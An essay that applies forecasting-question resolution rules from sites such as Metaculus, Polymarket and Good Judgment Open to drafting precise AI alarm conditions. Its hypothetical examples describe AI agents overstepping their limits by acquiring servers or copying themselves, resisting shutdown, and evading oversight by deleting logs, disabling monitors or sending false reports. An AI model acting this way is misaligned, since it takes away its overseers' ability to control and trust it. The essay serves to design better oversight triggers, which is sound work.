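# Forecasting-question resolution criteria as a model for drafting AI alarm conditions

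## What forecasting questions and AI alarm conditions have in common

An AI alarm condition is a statement, made in advance, that a described AI event would be reason for alarm or for a stated action. A forecasting question asks about a future event and is published on a website with rules for deciding the answer, so that people can assign probabilities to it or bet on it. In both cases, someone describes an event before it happens and someone must later judge whether what happened fits the description. Forecasting platforms routinely make that judgement using written rules.

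Alarm conditions rarely come with such rules. An invented example is "If an AI system ever starts pursuing goals of its own, we should stop and rethink." Suppose a company reports a year later that one of its AI agents (a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) rented extra servers during a software job without being asked. The condition doesn't specify whether this counts as the agent pursuing its own goals.

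A person who would rather not stop and rethink can dispute what the sentence meant. They can say the agent rented the servers to finish a job that a human had given it, so the goal was never its own. Someone else will answer that no human gave it the goal of getting more servers, and the sentence fits both readings about equally well. The same person can also dispute what happened, since the logs may be incomplete, or an engineer may have left a line in a settings file telling the agent to add capacity when it ran short. Even when people agree on the meaning and the facts, they can dispute who gets to decide whether the sentence came true. The company has an interest in the answer, outside researchers have not seen the logs, and the author of the sentence may say that this isn't what they had in mind. People can raise any of these objections in good faith, which is part of why the objections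 are hard to rule out.

Bettors do the same even when the rules are written down. In June 2026, a $345 million market on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events, stalled because traders could not agree whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Another Polymarket contract asked whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but did not file its report of the sale until 1 June. One side cited the sale, but Polymarket said that nothing had confirmed it within the contract's time frame.

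Polymarket traders who bet on a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah disagreed about whether Israel's truce with the Lebanese government counted under the wording of the bet. The dispute then shifted to who had the authority to decide. Garrick Wilhelm, who had bet $567 that there would be no deal, discovered that Polymarket would not make the decision. According to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, the decision belonged to holders of a cryptocurrency token, most of them anonymous.

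The case most like an alarm condition is a private bet made outside any forecasting platform. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "restaurant" and "regularly sells" meant, and an arbiter had to decide and tighten the terms. The problem was with the ordinary words rather than the date or the price, and an alarm condition usually contains little besides ordinary words.

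Only the part of an alarm condition that describes an event can borrow from forecasting. The sentence about AI goals also includes a response, stopping to rethink, which expresses what its author values. Metaculus, a forecasting site, makes a similar distinction in its FAQ, where it contrasts its questions with an opinion poll that asks how worried people are about the environment. Such a poll has no right answer, but the question of whether an event occurred can have one if the event is described well enough. Two people who disagree completely about how alarming an event would be can still agree in advance on how to recognise it.

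### One question from opening to resolution

Metaculus once asked, "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" To propose a question like this now, a writer submits a headline, which is the short question that readers see, and resolution criteria, the binding text that determines which outcomes settle the question and how. Volunteer moderators review the draft and may ask for changes. Once the question opens, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* strongly discourage further changes to the text, because people have already submitted forecasts on the old wording.

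While the question is open, forecasters enter probabilities and revise them as news comes in, and Metaculus combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. Forecasting stops at the closing date. The resolver, which can be a person, body or procedure, then resolves the question by declaring its official outcome. In this case unemployment fell below 5% before the time was up, and the question resolved No. When events settle a question early, Metaculus can move the effective closing time back so that forecasters don't earn points for predicting a known outcome. Forecasters receive their scores after the question resolves.

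A platform has to fix a question's meaning beforehand because forecasters' scores depend on how the question is resolved. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, uses the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome for each possible answer. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. In the worked example in GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a forecaster who gave 70% to an event that did happen scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. Had the resolver declared that the event did not happen, the same forecast would have scored (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.3)² = 0.98. A forecaster who gives Yes a probability *p* scores 2(1 − *p*)² on a Yes and 2*p*² on a No. For any forecast above 50%, the gap between these scores is 4*p* − 2, so the verdict matters most to the most confident forecasters. The gap is starker when money is involved. Under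 the rules in Polymarket's *Resolution*, a token for the winning outcome pays $1 and a token for the losing one pays nothing.

If the text allows two reasonable readings, a resolver who picks one after the event takes points or money from careful readers who held the other. Metaculus therefore compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, whose terms forecasters accept by taking part. It also points out that a combined forecast carries little information if the forecasters were answering different questions. Alarm conditions have this second problem too, even though nobody scores them. Ten people who sign the sentence about AI goals may appear to agree while each has a different event in mind.

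Metaculus holds that a community of readers should be able to agree, both before and after the event, on whether an outcome satisfies a question's terms. Agreement beforehand is easy to neglect because nobody has yet had a reason to test the wording. But it is also easier to reach then, since nobody yet knows which reading will suit them.

### The platforms

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Its users state probabilities and don't trade. Only its administrators can resolve public questions, and its competition rules leave the final resolution to Metaculus's sole discretion. Artificial intelligence is one of its main subjects. Metaculus is now a public benefit corporation and remains active. Metaculus (2026) lists a tournament with a $5,000 prize pool running until 1 January 2027, and Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus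 Prediction Contest* (2026) announces another contest there with $10,000 for the best forecasters.

Good Judgment Open belongs to Good Judgment Inc, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a multi-year research project on crowd forecasting. Its users also give probabilities and compete on accuracy. The company may consult outside experts on doubtful cases but makes the final decision itself. Its resolution policy dates from September 2020 and was still on the site in December 2025.

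Polymarket is a prediction market where people bet real money. On its international platform, a proposed outcome stands unless another user challenges it, and holders of the UMA token vote on persistent disputes. The company returned to the American market this year through a separate, federally regulated exchange, after what AP's *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026) calls four years in exile. That exchange handled $17.3 billion in trades in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than the international platform's $17.1 billion, according to CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Lays Off Employees and Ends Contractor Deals* (2026). Regulators are investigating whether Polymarket kept American users off the international platform, as it promised in a 2022 settlement. IBTimes UK's *Trump's CFTC Probes Kalshi and Polymarket While Defending Prediction Markets* reported no public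 enforcement action as of mid-November.

Kalshi is a regulated American exchange and by far the largest of the five by money traded, with $141.9 billion in the same quarter, according to CryptoPotato. It settles disputes itself. It is overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of derivatives, which designated it a contract market on 3 November 2020 (CFTC, 2026). The regulator is suing Arkansas to defend its sole authority over markets like Kalshi's. It is also investigating whether Kalshi properly notified it of dozens of contracts, though it has announced no charges. On 13 November it suspended Kalshi's markets on which words President Trump would use, because Kalshi had not adequately shown that they were safe from manipulation, according to Coin Insider's *CFTC Orders Kalshi to Suspend Trump Mention Markets* (2026). Kalshi has until 11 December to respond.

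On Manifold, users trade in a play currency on questions that other users write, and whoever wrote a question usually resolves it. Traders can ask the writer about an unclear term, but one participant in the discussion *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* complained that the public answer gives the insight to whoever reads it first. Another thought the norm was "buyer beware" and that it was no good arguing after the event that the criteria had been ambiguous. Of the five arrangements, Manifold's is the closest to an ordinary alarm condition, where everyone asks the person who wrote it what it meant.

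### The clairvoyance test

To check a question for vague wording, question writers imagine giving it to a clairvoyant who can see the whole future, and consider whether the clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria had been met. Metaculus credits this test to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. "Will 2027 be especially hot?" fails because even someone who knew every thermometer reading could not tell what "especially" means. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking instead whether a named NASA temperature record will rank 2027 as the warmest year.

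Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that has trouble passing. The guidelines list it with questions about whether the United States will decline as a world power and whether two countries will be at war. The answers to all three would be good to know, but the AI question is hard to resolve because it is unclear how to define a goal or tell one type of AI goal from another. The alarm statement about an AI having goals of its own is nearly the same and has the same problem. Someone who saw every log of the agent that rented the servers, and every number inside the model, would still have to decide whether getting the servers was the AI's own goal or a step towards a human's.

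The clairvoyant knows everything that happens, so any disagreement with the clairvoyant must come from the wording rather than the facts or evidence. This makes the test good at detecting disputes over meaning, even in sentences that look precise. In the Strategy case, a clairvoyant would have foreseen the bitcoin sale in the last days of May and the filing on 1 June, but would still have needed to know which of the two the contract was about. Passing the test doesn't prevent the other two disputes, because ordinary people have to rely on sources and accept somebody's verdict. A condition can be clear about an event inside a company's servers that no outsider will ever be able to check.

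When a question fails, Metaculus recommends replacing it with several specific, testable questions on the same theme. For American decline, it suggests asking whether the United States will lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether publicly held federal debt will rise above 200% of GDP. Metaculus doesn't do this for its AI example, but the same method applies. Instead of asking about "goals of its own", one might ask whether a developer will report before 2028 that its AI system obtained computing resources that its instructions had forbidden. One might also ask whether an outside evaluator will report that a system tried to copy itself to a machine it had no permission to use.

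The answer to both questions is No in the story of the rented servers, because nobody had forbidden the rental and the agent copied nothing. Some readers will think this is too lenient. The exercise is meant largely to draw out such objections now, while the author can still change "forbidden" to "not authorised".

Splitting the question creates a difficulty that forecasters don't have. Metaculus can publish three questions on American decline, each with its own probability, without having to combine them. But people either respond to an alarm or they don't, so whoever drafts the condition has to decide in advance whether one Yes is enough, all are needed, or different answers call for different responses. If this is left open, people who used to argue about what counts as a goal will argue about how many signs of one are enough.

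There is a reasonable case against this much precision. GJ Open deliberately keeps some questions loose, especially military ones, reasoning that an important event can happen in many ways and a question tied to one or two scenarios may miss it. An AI event that deserves alarm could well take a form that no list of propositions covers. But loose wording works for Good Judgment because the company makes the final decision on how questions resolve, and forecasters who dislike such questions can skip them. If an alarm condition is loosely worded and has no agreed judge, anyone who wants to explain the event away can use the loose wording to do so.

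## Writing the condition: terms, dates and sources

Every Polymarket question has a title and a set of rules that specify the source of the answer, the end date and how to handle unclear cases. Polymarket warns traders that the title describes the question, but the question is resolved according to the rules. Someone drafting an alarm condition can borrow most of these kinds of rules from forecasting platforms, although a few are better suited to contests between forecasters than to alarms.

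### Headline, definitions and examples

Under Metaculus's checklist for approving questions, the headline should make neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria. This matters even more for alarm conditions, because the headline is the part people repeat. Suppose the headline is "AI escapes human control", but an agent can meet the criteria by reaching any computer outside its test environment. If an agent reaches one because an engineer misconfigured a firewall, critics will say, with some justification, that nothing escaped anyone's control. A headline can also claim too little. If it is "AI kills people" and the criteria require 100 deaths, then after an accident that kills three, many readers will believe the condition has been met and its author is backing out.

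A short line can't hold every threshold, so some gap will remain. Metaculus calls the matching more of an art than a science and suggests deleting any complication that doesn't make the question more insightful. Writers can put the remaining complications in the fine print, the detailed part of the criteria that covers definitions and edge cases. But the fine print is as binding as the rest. For example, "An AI agent attacks a company" becomes a much weaker condition if the fine print excludes agents taking part in a security test.

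Metaculus advises question writers not to worry about being too pedantic in their definitions. In one Polymarket bet, traders put more than $59 million on whether the company would launch its American platform before the end of 2025. In November it opened the platform to a small group of testers, and according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), traders disagreed about whether that made it "live", a word the bet had left undefined. An AI condition that uses "released" or "deployed" is ambiguous in the same way, since a developer can let a few customers try a model long before the public gets it. The condition could define release as the first day on which any member of the public can sign up, or as the first day on which anyone outside the company can use the model. The second definition will usually trigger the alarm earlier.

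Definitions can be unclear too. For example, somebody can ask whether a contractor is "outside the company". Metaculus tells question writers to imagine borderline cases and say how each plausible one would resolve. Including only plausible cases keeps the list finite, but it leaves some cases out. An alarm condition that names an AI company or model should also say in advance that a renamed or merged successor counts. When MicroStrategy became Strategy, Polymarket's market on the name change treated the two as one company, according to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of how past markets were decided. For dates ten years or more away, Metaculus generally prefers to adjust sums of money for inflation. Without that adjustment, a condition about an AI accident costing $1 billion would get easier to meet as prices rise.

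Most writing about AI danger is what Metaculus would call background, meaning why the event matters, what led up to it and what the author fears. On Metaculus, only the resolution criteria count, and they are supposed to be self-contained. This keeps people from conceding that an event fits the wording and then quoting an earlier paragraph to show that the author meant something worse. Metaculus admits that in rare cases, and on some older questions, the background has to help decide the outcome because the criteria don't say enough. If an author writes only one sentence of criteria, readers will probably use the whole essay to judge whether the condition has been met.

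The checklist also discourages criteria that depend on another Metaculus question. A link shortens the text but hides its complexity. Writing the terms out again encourages people to reread them, and they may find an ambiguity. An alarm condition that says "loses control, as defined in our earlier statement" has the same problem, so its author should copy the definition in.

Examples cause trouble because readers disagree about whether a list is complete or only illustrative. GJ Open treats examples as illustrations unless the question states otherwise, so an event can count without appearing among them. Suppose a condition covers an agent that "interferes with human oversight, e.g. by deleting logs or disabling a monitor", and an agent instead sends its supervisors a false report. If the list is illustrative, nobody can dismiss the report just because it isn't listed, but someone could still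 argue that it is too unlike the two examples. GJ Open decides such disputes itself. An author without a judge might use a closed list and accept that it will miss some cases, or keep the open list and add a general test, such as "any act that prevents the supervisors from learning what the agent did".

### Conditions that wait for someone to say something

Some alarm conditions depend on somebody's choice of words, such as "I'll worry when the experts admit it's dangerous" or "we should stop when a lab declares that it has lost control." Metaculus advises against writing forecasting questions this way. Its examples of poor questions include when the losing candidate in the 2020 American presidential election would concede, and whether any federal body would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. People under great pressure to make a statement they are reluctant to make often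 choose vaguer or softer words. Metaculus reports that such questions frequently end in polarised debates and unsatisfying resolutions, however broadly writers define the acceptable wording.

An AI company would be under at least as much pressure not to declare that it had lost control of a system, since doing so could bring lawsuits and frighten customers. It might instead say that an agent "operated outside expected parameters" and that engineers "restored normal operation". People who were already alarmed would call this a declaration, while the company would say it had described a fault. A condition that requires experts to "admit" something would also need to specify who counts as an expert and how many are needed, and the word "admit" assumes that they already believe it and are holding it back.

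Metaculus makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms. A Polymarket question about an American recession in 2025 depended on whether the National Bureau of Economic Research would announce one, and according to Polymarket Guide, other definitions did not count. "Recession" works here because the bureau is the widely accepted authority and announces recessions publicly. An AI developer's safety policy could supply a similar term if it defined a level of danger and required the company to announce when a model had reached it. But the company has a stake in the announcement and can rewrite the policy. An author who relies on such a policy should copy the definition into the condition, with the policy's date, so that later edits to the policy don't change the condition.

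Metaculus recommends basing questions on concrete actions or information. For example, "A lab declares that it has lost control" might become "a lab reports that one of its agents kept running for more than an hour after staff tried to shut it down". The lab can then describe the event in any words, so a technical report counts as much as an admission that it lost control. The new wording doesn't help if the lab publishes nothing.

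### Dates

Metaculus asks for absolute dates, such as 26 September 2021, instead of phrases like "in this century" or "after the opening of this question". A reader ten years later may struggle to work out when "the next 100 years" began. Statements about AI are full of "soon", "within two years" and "the next generation of models", and people copy them without the original date. An absolute date keeps the deadline from moving when a statement is repeated.

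A date is ambiguous without a time zone. Metaculus uses Coordinated Universal Time unless the question specifies another zone, while GJ Open uses Pacific Time. A model that a San Francisco company released at 6 p.m. on 31 December 2027 would be too late for a Metaculus question about releases before 1 January 2028, but in time for the same question on GJ Open. The problem also arose in a Polymarket market on whether there would be another airliner evacuation before March. Someone proposed "No" just after midnight in New York, but the Federal Aviation Administration, the source of the data, reports incidents in local time, and in Hawaii it was still February. According to Polymarket Guide, "No" could not be confirmed until 5 a.m. in New York.

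Even the word "before" can be misread. GJ Open gives the example of a question about an event "before 31 December 2015", where the deadline is 23:59:59 on 31 December. Many readers would assume it was a day earlier. Stating the last minute that counts, with its time zone, is safer.

GJ Open also distinguishes "before" or "by" a date from "as of" a date. A question about something happening by a date generally closes as soon as it happens, whereas an "as of" question stays open and is resolved by the situation on that date. Suppose an AI system can reliably break into hospital networks in June, and the developer withdraws it in September. An alarm condition about what AI systems can do "by" December would have been met in June, but if it said "as of" December, the developer could argue that no such system still exists.

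Drafters can easily overlook events that happened before the text was published. GJ Open counts only events after a question's launch, except in questions about totals over a stated period. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026, then discovered that Facebook had already done so. The question resolved ambiguously. Forecasting questions need a rule about earlier events because they are meant to test predictions. An alarm condition has less reason to exclude such events. If someone publishes a condition in June and learns in December that the event took place in April, the event is just as alarming. But unless the text says that earlier events count, anyone who dislikes the result can object that the condition covered only future events.

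### The event or the report of it

The Strategy market introduced earlier shows how much can depend on a missing clause about dates. The fullest account comes from Galaxy (2026), a financial company that held "Yes" shares and so had an interest in the outcome. Under Polymarket's rules, the market would resolve "Yes" if Strategy sold any of its bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May. The main sources were information from the company and data from the bitcoin network, with a consensus of credible reporting as a backup. The rules set no deadline for this information to appear.

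The late-May sale brought in about $2.5 million and was only 0.0038% of Strategy's holdings, but the rules used the word "any". When the company's filing appeared on 1 June, the price of a "Yes" share, which is also the market's estimate of the probability, rose from about 10 cents to about 80. One trader, believing the filing had settled the matter, spent more than half a million dollars on around 700,000 shares at roughly 76 cents each. At 1 p.m. that day Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." "Yes" shares fell below one cent within seconds.

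Traders disputed the "No" outcome twice, which sent it to a vote of token holders. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported "No". Two traders then sued Polymarket and its chief executive in New York on 3 July. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026), their complaint states that Strategy's filing was the market's designated source and disclosed the sale.

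Galaxy thinks the original rules were about the event and that the note changed them afterwards. It concedes that someone could argue in good faith that a market can't resolve on information that didn't exist at the deadline, but points out that this wasn't in the rules either. Galaxy's financial interest is a reason for caution, but the wording supports its reading, because the condition was that Strategy "sells" by the date. GJ Open would have reached the same result by default, because it closes questions based on when events happened, not when the media reported them, even if it has to move the closing date back afterwards. Polymarket's 30 June and 31 December contracts on the same sale resolved "Yes" without a dispute.

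Galaxy recommends labelling every market in advance as about either an event or its confirmation, and stating the standard of evidence. Some Polymarket questions already come close. In a market on whether an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or above would happen before August 2025, the United States Geological Survey had until 7 August to list any earthquake that happened before the deadline. Polymarket Guide describes this as separating the event deadline from the data deadline. A similar sentence in the Strategy market's rules would have settled how to resolve it, whichever outcome its author wanted.

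The choice matters more for AI alarms because the company involved often controls the report. If a condition says only that something must happen "by 31 December", and people later read this as requiring confirmation by then, a developer can avoid the alarm by publishing in January, even without planning to, since investigations take time. Dating the condition by the event removes most of the problem. A grace period for confirmation also helps, but it should be long and may not need to end. Polymarket eventually has to pay one side, so it can't wait for evidence forever. A person who promised to be alarmed by something that happened in 2027 can still be alarmed when the logs come out in 2030, although any action they promised may by then be too late.

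### Revisions and reversals

First reports are often wrong. GJ Open resolves questions on the first released figure and ignores later revisions unless the question specifies otherwise. According to Polymarket Guide, Polymarket voters generally prefer official final data when a market doesn't specify which data to use. The earthquake market allowed 24 hours for the survey to revise a magnitude. Metaculus can correct a resolution that turns out to be wrong, and some of its questions provide for a second resolution if final results differ from initial ones.

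GJ Open's rule prevents endless reopening. If an evaluator reports that a model passed a dangerous-capability test and later lowers the score slightly after removing some faulty questions, nobody can use the new score to cancel the alarm. The rule works badly when the first report is false, for example when a human employee turns out to have carried out a reported AI attack. Forecasters can tolerate an occasional bad score, but people who have halted a research programme will want to know if the reason for halting it no longer holds. The drafter could let the first report justify a temporary response and require the final report for a lasting one. The drafter would then need to define two thresholds and should state in the condition how long to wait for the final report.

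On GJ Open, a later court decision does not affect a question about an announcement. If the question is about a law or order taking effect, a court decision matters only if it blocks the measure before it takes effect, so a law that is blocked after coming into force still counts. Someone who writes "I'll take this seriously when a government bans an AI model" should therefore say whether announcing the ban is enough, because otherwise people can say after a successful appeal that there was never a ban.

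### Sources

A question may name a source either because it is about what that source will do or because the source is a way to find out the answer. In Metaculus's examples, a question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic is about the organisation's behaviour, while one about whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA is about the temperature. Unless the question's author stresses otherwise, Metaculus assumes that the question is about the true answer.

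Polymarket's markets on executive orders, by contrast, require the order to appear in the Federal Register, the American government's official journal, by noon the following day. If it doesn't, the market resolves "No" even if the president signed it. The named source is overruled only in unusual cases, such as when a price feed briefly shows bitcoin at $1 or hackers seem to have tampered with the data.

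An alarm condition might end "according to the developer's incident report". The developer could blame a human mistake in that report, and a month later a former employee could publish logs showing that the agent acted without instructions. If only the report counts, the developer gets to judge its own conduct. When the source has something to lose, it therefore seems better by default to let the condition depend on what actually happened, so that the logs count. But someone must then decide whether the logs are genuine, which reopens the argument that naming a source was supposed to prevent. The author can limit this by naming more than one source and stating which prevails when they disagree.

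A clause saying that a fallback source "may" be used leaves unclear when to use it. Polymarket's market on the winner of the 2025 Detroit Grand Prix named IndyCar's official information as the primary source and added that a consensus of credible reporting "may also be used". Its market on the Democratic nominee for mayor of New York named the first announcement of the results and said that an overwhelming consensus "may suffice". Polymarket Guide recounts that voters insisted on official confirmation for the race but accepted the press consensus for the nomination. The clauses were nearly the same, but "may" left voters free to treat them differently. An alarm condition can remove that discretion by stating when the fallback applies: "If the developer has published no report within 90 days, use the evaluator's report."

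In judging news reports, GJ Open trusts outlets in free countries over those where media freedom is in doubt. It gives high credibility to large Western outlets with good reputations and less to small local ones, which it judges case by case. It makes a useful exception for sources that are generally unreliable but authoritative on one subject. Syria's official news agency, for example, is not generally credible but may be good enough for announcements by the Syrian government. Similarly, an AI company's blog is a good source for what the company announced but a poor one for whether its model is safe. Ranking sources by size and reputation suits AI less well, because a small research group may be the first to find a technical failure, and large newspapers may only repeat what the group says.

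A source may also disappear. If Metaculus judges a source to be defunct, obsolete or inadequate, its administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent. A question can override this by specifying that it will resolve ambiguously if the source is unavailable, or that it tracks that source regardless of what others publish. Without administrators to make that judgment, anyone who dislikes what a source reported can call it inadequate. An alarm condition is safer if it includes a fallback source and a clear trigger for switching to it, such as twelve months without an update.

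Changes of method are harder to notice because the source is still there. Metaculus lists a constant methodology among the assumptions that questions leave unstated. If an evaluator replaces its test with a harder one under the same name, a model that would have passed last year now fails. Naming the test version in the condition prevents this, as long as somebody still runs that version.

A good source should also be easy to check. Metaculus recommends numerical data that a reliable public source publishes regularly, and it rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless important enough to justify the effort. Many of the AI events that people fear would fail this test, because finding out why an agent did something can take weeks. For those events, the drafter can make the condition depend on the published finding of an investigator chosen in advance.

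### Two draft AI conditions, clause by clause

The following invented conditions use two common measures of AI progress. The first is "A company trains an AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations before 2028." Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers through a vast amount of arithmetic, and the number of operations roughly measures the scale of the effort. The condition includes a number and a date, so it looks complete.

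"A company" excludes government laboratories, which the author probably didn't intend, and "any organisation" would fix that. "Trains" is harder to define because developers often build a new model on top of an older one. If the older model took 8 × 10²⁶ operations and the additional training took 3 × 10²⁶, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁷, and the model exceeds the threshold only if both count. The draft should state that both count, and whether discarded experiments do too. GJ Open does not round, so under its rules 1.001 × 10²⁷ would exceed the threshold. But if the developer keeps the figure secret, outsiders can only estimate it, and an estimate may run from 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁷. The condition needs to specify whether the central estimate or the lower end must exceed the threshold.

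The date has the same fault as the one in the Strategy market. A developer could finish training a model in December 2027, release it in March 2028 and publish nothing about its size, so that the first estimate appears in June. A repaired version might read: "Any organisation finishes training, by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027, an AI model whose total training, including that of any model it was built from but excluding discarded experiments, used more than 10²⁷ operations. The developer's published figure decides; if there is none by 31 December 2028, the central estimate of [a named research organisation] decides, as first published." This is clumsy, but most of the detail can go in the fine print. A developer who expects trouble could still publish a low figure. Letting the outside estimate prevail when the two differ by more than a stated factor would deal with that.

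The second draft is "A model that anyone can download becomes the best AI model in the world." People might find this alarming because a developer can't easily recall a model once others have copies. "Best" fails the clairvoyance test, so the author uses a public leaderboard that ranks models by score, and the condition becomes "a downloadable model is first on the leaderboard on 1 January 2028". "Downloadable" needs a definition that covers models with restrictive licences, and perhaps stolen ones. A leaderboard may have separate tables for coding and general use, and settings that change the order, so the condition has to name the site, the table and the settings. It also has to give a time of day. If the site is down at that time, the obvious fix is to use the first ranking it publishes after it returns.

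A market has to pay somebody, so it can break a tie by any rule traders know in advance, even alphabetical order. An arbitrary rule would be foolish in an alarm condition. If a downloadable model ties with the best closed one, whatever worried the author has already happened, so the text should say "first or joint first". Checking the ranking on a single day is doubtful for the same reason. A downloadable model that led the table through November and lost its place at Christmas would not count on 1 January, although copies of it would still be in circulation. The wording "at any time before 1 January" suits this worry better than "on 1 January".

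The leaderboard still doesn't support the headline "the best AI model in the world", because a developer could tune a model to do well on it without making the model the best at anything else. The Metaculus checklist would require a headline more like "A downloadable model tops a public leaderboard". If the author no longer finds that alarming, they need a different measure.

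## Criteria that miss the event they were written for

The condition about a downloadable model topping a leaderboard can also miss the event it was written for. The most capable model in the world might be free to download but never appear on the leaderboard because nobody entered it. More careful definitions would not prevent this or stop a developer from tuning a model for the leaderboard, because both problems come from what the author chose to measure.

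### How criteria and events come apart

Some criteria miss their event because they leave out an outcome that could easily happen, which question writers call underspecification. For example, a question might resolve Yes if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. Researchers might then publish an article showing that the software is better at transcribing HR meetings and worse at almost everything else, and the resolver couldn't tell from the criteria whether that counts. The condition "AI overtakes human hackers" has the same gap, because a system may be better than people at finding weaknesses in software and worse at using them.

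A spurious resolution is an outcome that fits a question's wording but not what the question was written to capture. One question, adapted from a real Good Judgment Project question, was whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill someone by 2018. The question was of interest because several countries claim parts of that sea, but the answer would also have been Yes if a battleship had accidentally run over a fishing boat and killed someone. Another was whether an AI lab would be nationalised by 2024. If the United States took over General Motors to save its car factories, it would also acquire a self-driving research division, and a literal reader could say that it had nationalised an AI lab.

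The obvious fix is to include the cause in the criteria, for instance by requiring a death "in a clash between armed forces". Witnesses can usually tell a clash from a collision, but a government's reasons for a takeover are harder to establish, and an AI agent's reasons are harder still. Changing "an AI agent deletes a company's backups" to "an AI agent deletes a company's backups in order to avoid being shut down" excludes ordinary software faults, but every future case will then involve an argument about motive.

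A trivial pathway is an unrelated cause that mostly decides how a question resolves. One question asked when an AI would play Angry Birds at a superhuman level without hardcoded knowledge, meaning facts about the game that programmers had put in by hand. Players fire birds at structures, so the question looked like a way to track AI's progress in grasping how objects fall and topple. But the answer depended mostly on whether somebody with enough money and skill would decide to try. Few researchers took an active interest in the yearly competition, and performance had even declined. Similarly, how much practice the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 would need in 2020 depended on whether OpenAI chose to build another player.

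In an alarm condition, a trivial pathway of this sort usually keeps the alarm from going off. If nobody runs the test, the condition stays unmet, and people who were never worried can cite that as evidence that AI has not reached the dangerous level.

A badly set threshold can make a question useless even when it measures the right thing. Asking whether global investment in AI research will be below $100 trillion in a given year is not very informative, although a threshold between about $30 billion and $1 trillion might have been in 2021. Asking when AI could do 100% of jobs is also a poor question, because the last few jobs might be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons, and a threshold of 99.999% could give a very different date.

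Forecasters generally want a threshold whose outcome is uncertain. An alarm author doesn't need that uncertainty, and may be right to choose an event with a 1% chance if it would be terrible. But the author should still check which requirement is likely to be met last. The condition "AI can do every task of a professional hacker" might go unmet for years because a single task involves picking a physical lock.

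In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Juan Gil of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, classifies the same problems differently. He calls a question ambiguous if it is unclear how it should resolve, misaligned if its wording departs from what the asker cares about, and uncompelling if forecasters aren't interested in it. Spurious resolutions, trivial pathways and bad thresholds would mostly count as misalignment, but separating them is more useful to a drafter because they need different fixes. Gil's "uncompelling" category is still worth keeping, because if a condition bores everyone, nobody may be checking it when the event happens.

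Gil's example of misalignment is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile. North Korea launched one, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The department declined to comment for national security reasons, so the market resolved No. Gil doesn't think the contract's writers were obviously foolish to use the department's statements as a proxy, since they usually do track launches, but the proxy failed in this prominent case.

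Like Good Judgment, Gil sees a use for loose wording when a trusted arbiter resolves the question, but he limits it to cases where tight criteria seem likely to miss the event.

People can also deliberately cause a mismatch between criteria and the event they were written for. Gil quotes an account of a Polymarket question on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, in which somebody tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and offered more. The count was supposed to measure his habits, but a bettor could pay him to change it. An AI developer that wants to avoid an alarm has more money to spend and more ways to do it. It could stop training just short of a published threshold, or split one model into two that work together.

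### False alarms and missed events

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, stated the aim as a pair of probabilities in his AI governance research agenda. Let E be the important event, or a near occurrence of it, and let Y mean that the indicator has reached its target. For an alarm condition, Y means that the criteria are satisfied. Dafoe wants both of these to be close to 1:

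- P(Y | E), the probability that the criteria are satisfied if the event happens
- P(not Y | not E), the probability that they are not satisfied if it doesn't

The fishing boat example has a low P(not Y | not E), because the criteria can be met without a conflict. The Angry Birds question risks a low P(Y | E), because AI could become good at reasoning about physical objects without anybody entering the competition. Dafoe warns against indicators that people can game and noisy ones that depend on irrelevant factors, such as whether a target happens to become a symbol for researchers.

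An invented example shows how much a small error rate can matter. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening before the deadline, and the criteria catch it 90% of the time. Suppose also that when the event doesn't happen, something else satisfies the criteria 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, the event happens in 100 and the alarm goes off in 90 of them. It also goes off in 45 of the 900 cases without the event. The share of alarms that are real is

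P(E | Y) = 90 / (90 + 45) ≈ 0.67.

If the false-alarm rate is 20% instead, the criteria still catch nine events out of ten, but they also produce 180 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are correct falls to 90 / 270, or about 0.33. The false-alarm rate has such a large effect because it applies to the 900 cases in which nothing happens.

Whether 0.33 is acceptable depends on the response. It would be good for a condition that leads to an outside investigation but poor for one that closes a laboratory. People may also stop responding after the second or third false alarm, which the calculation doesn't include.

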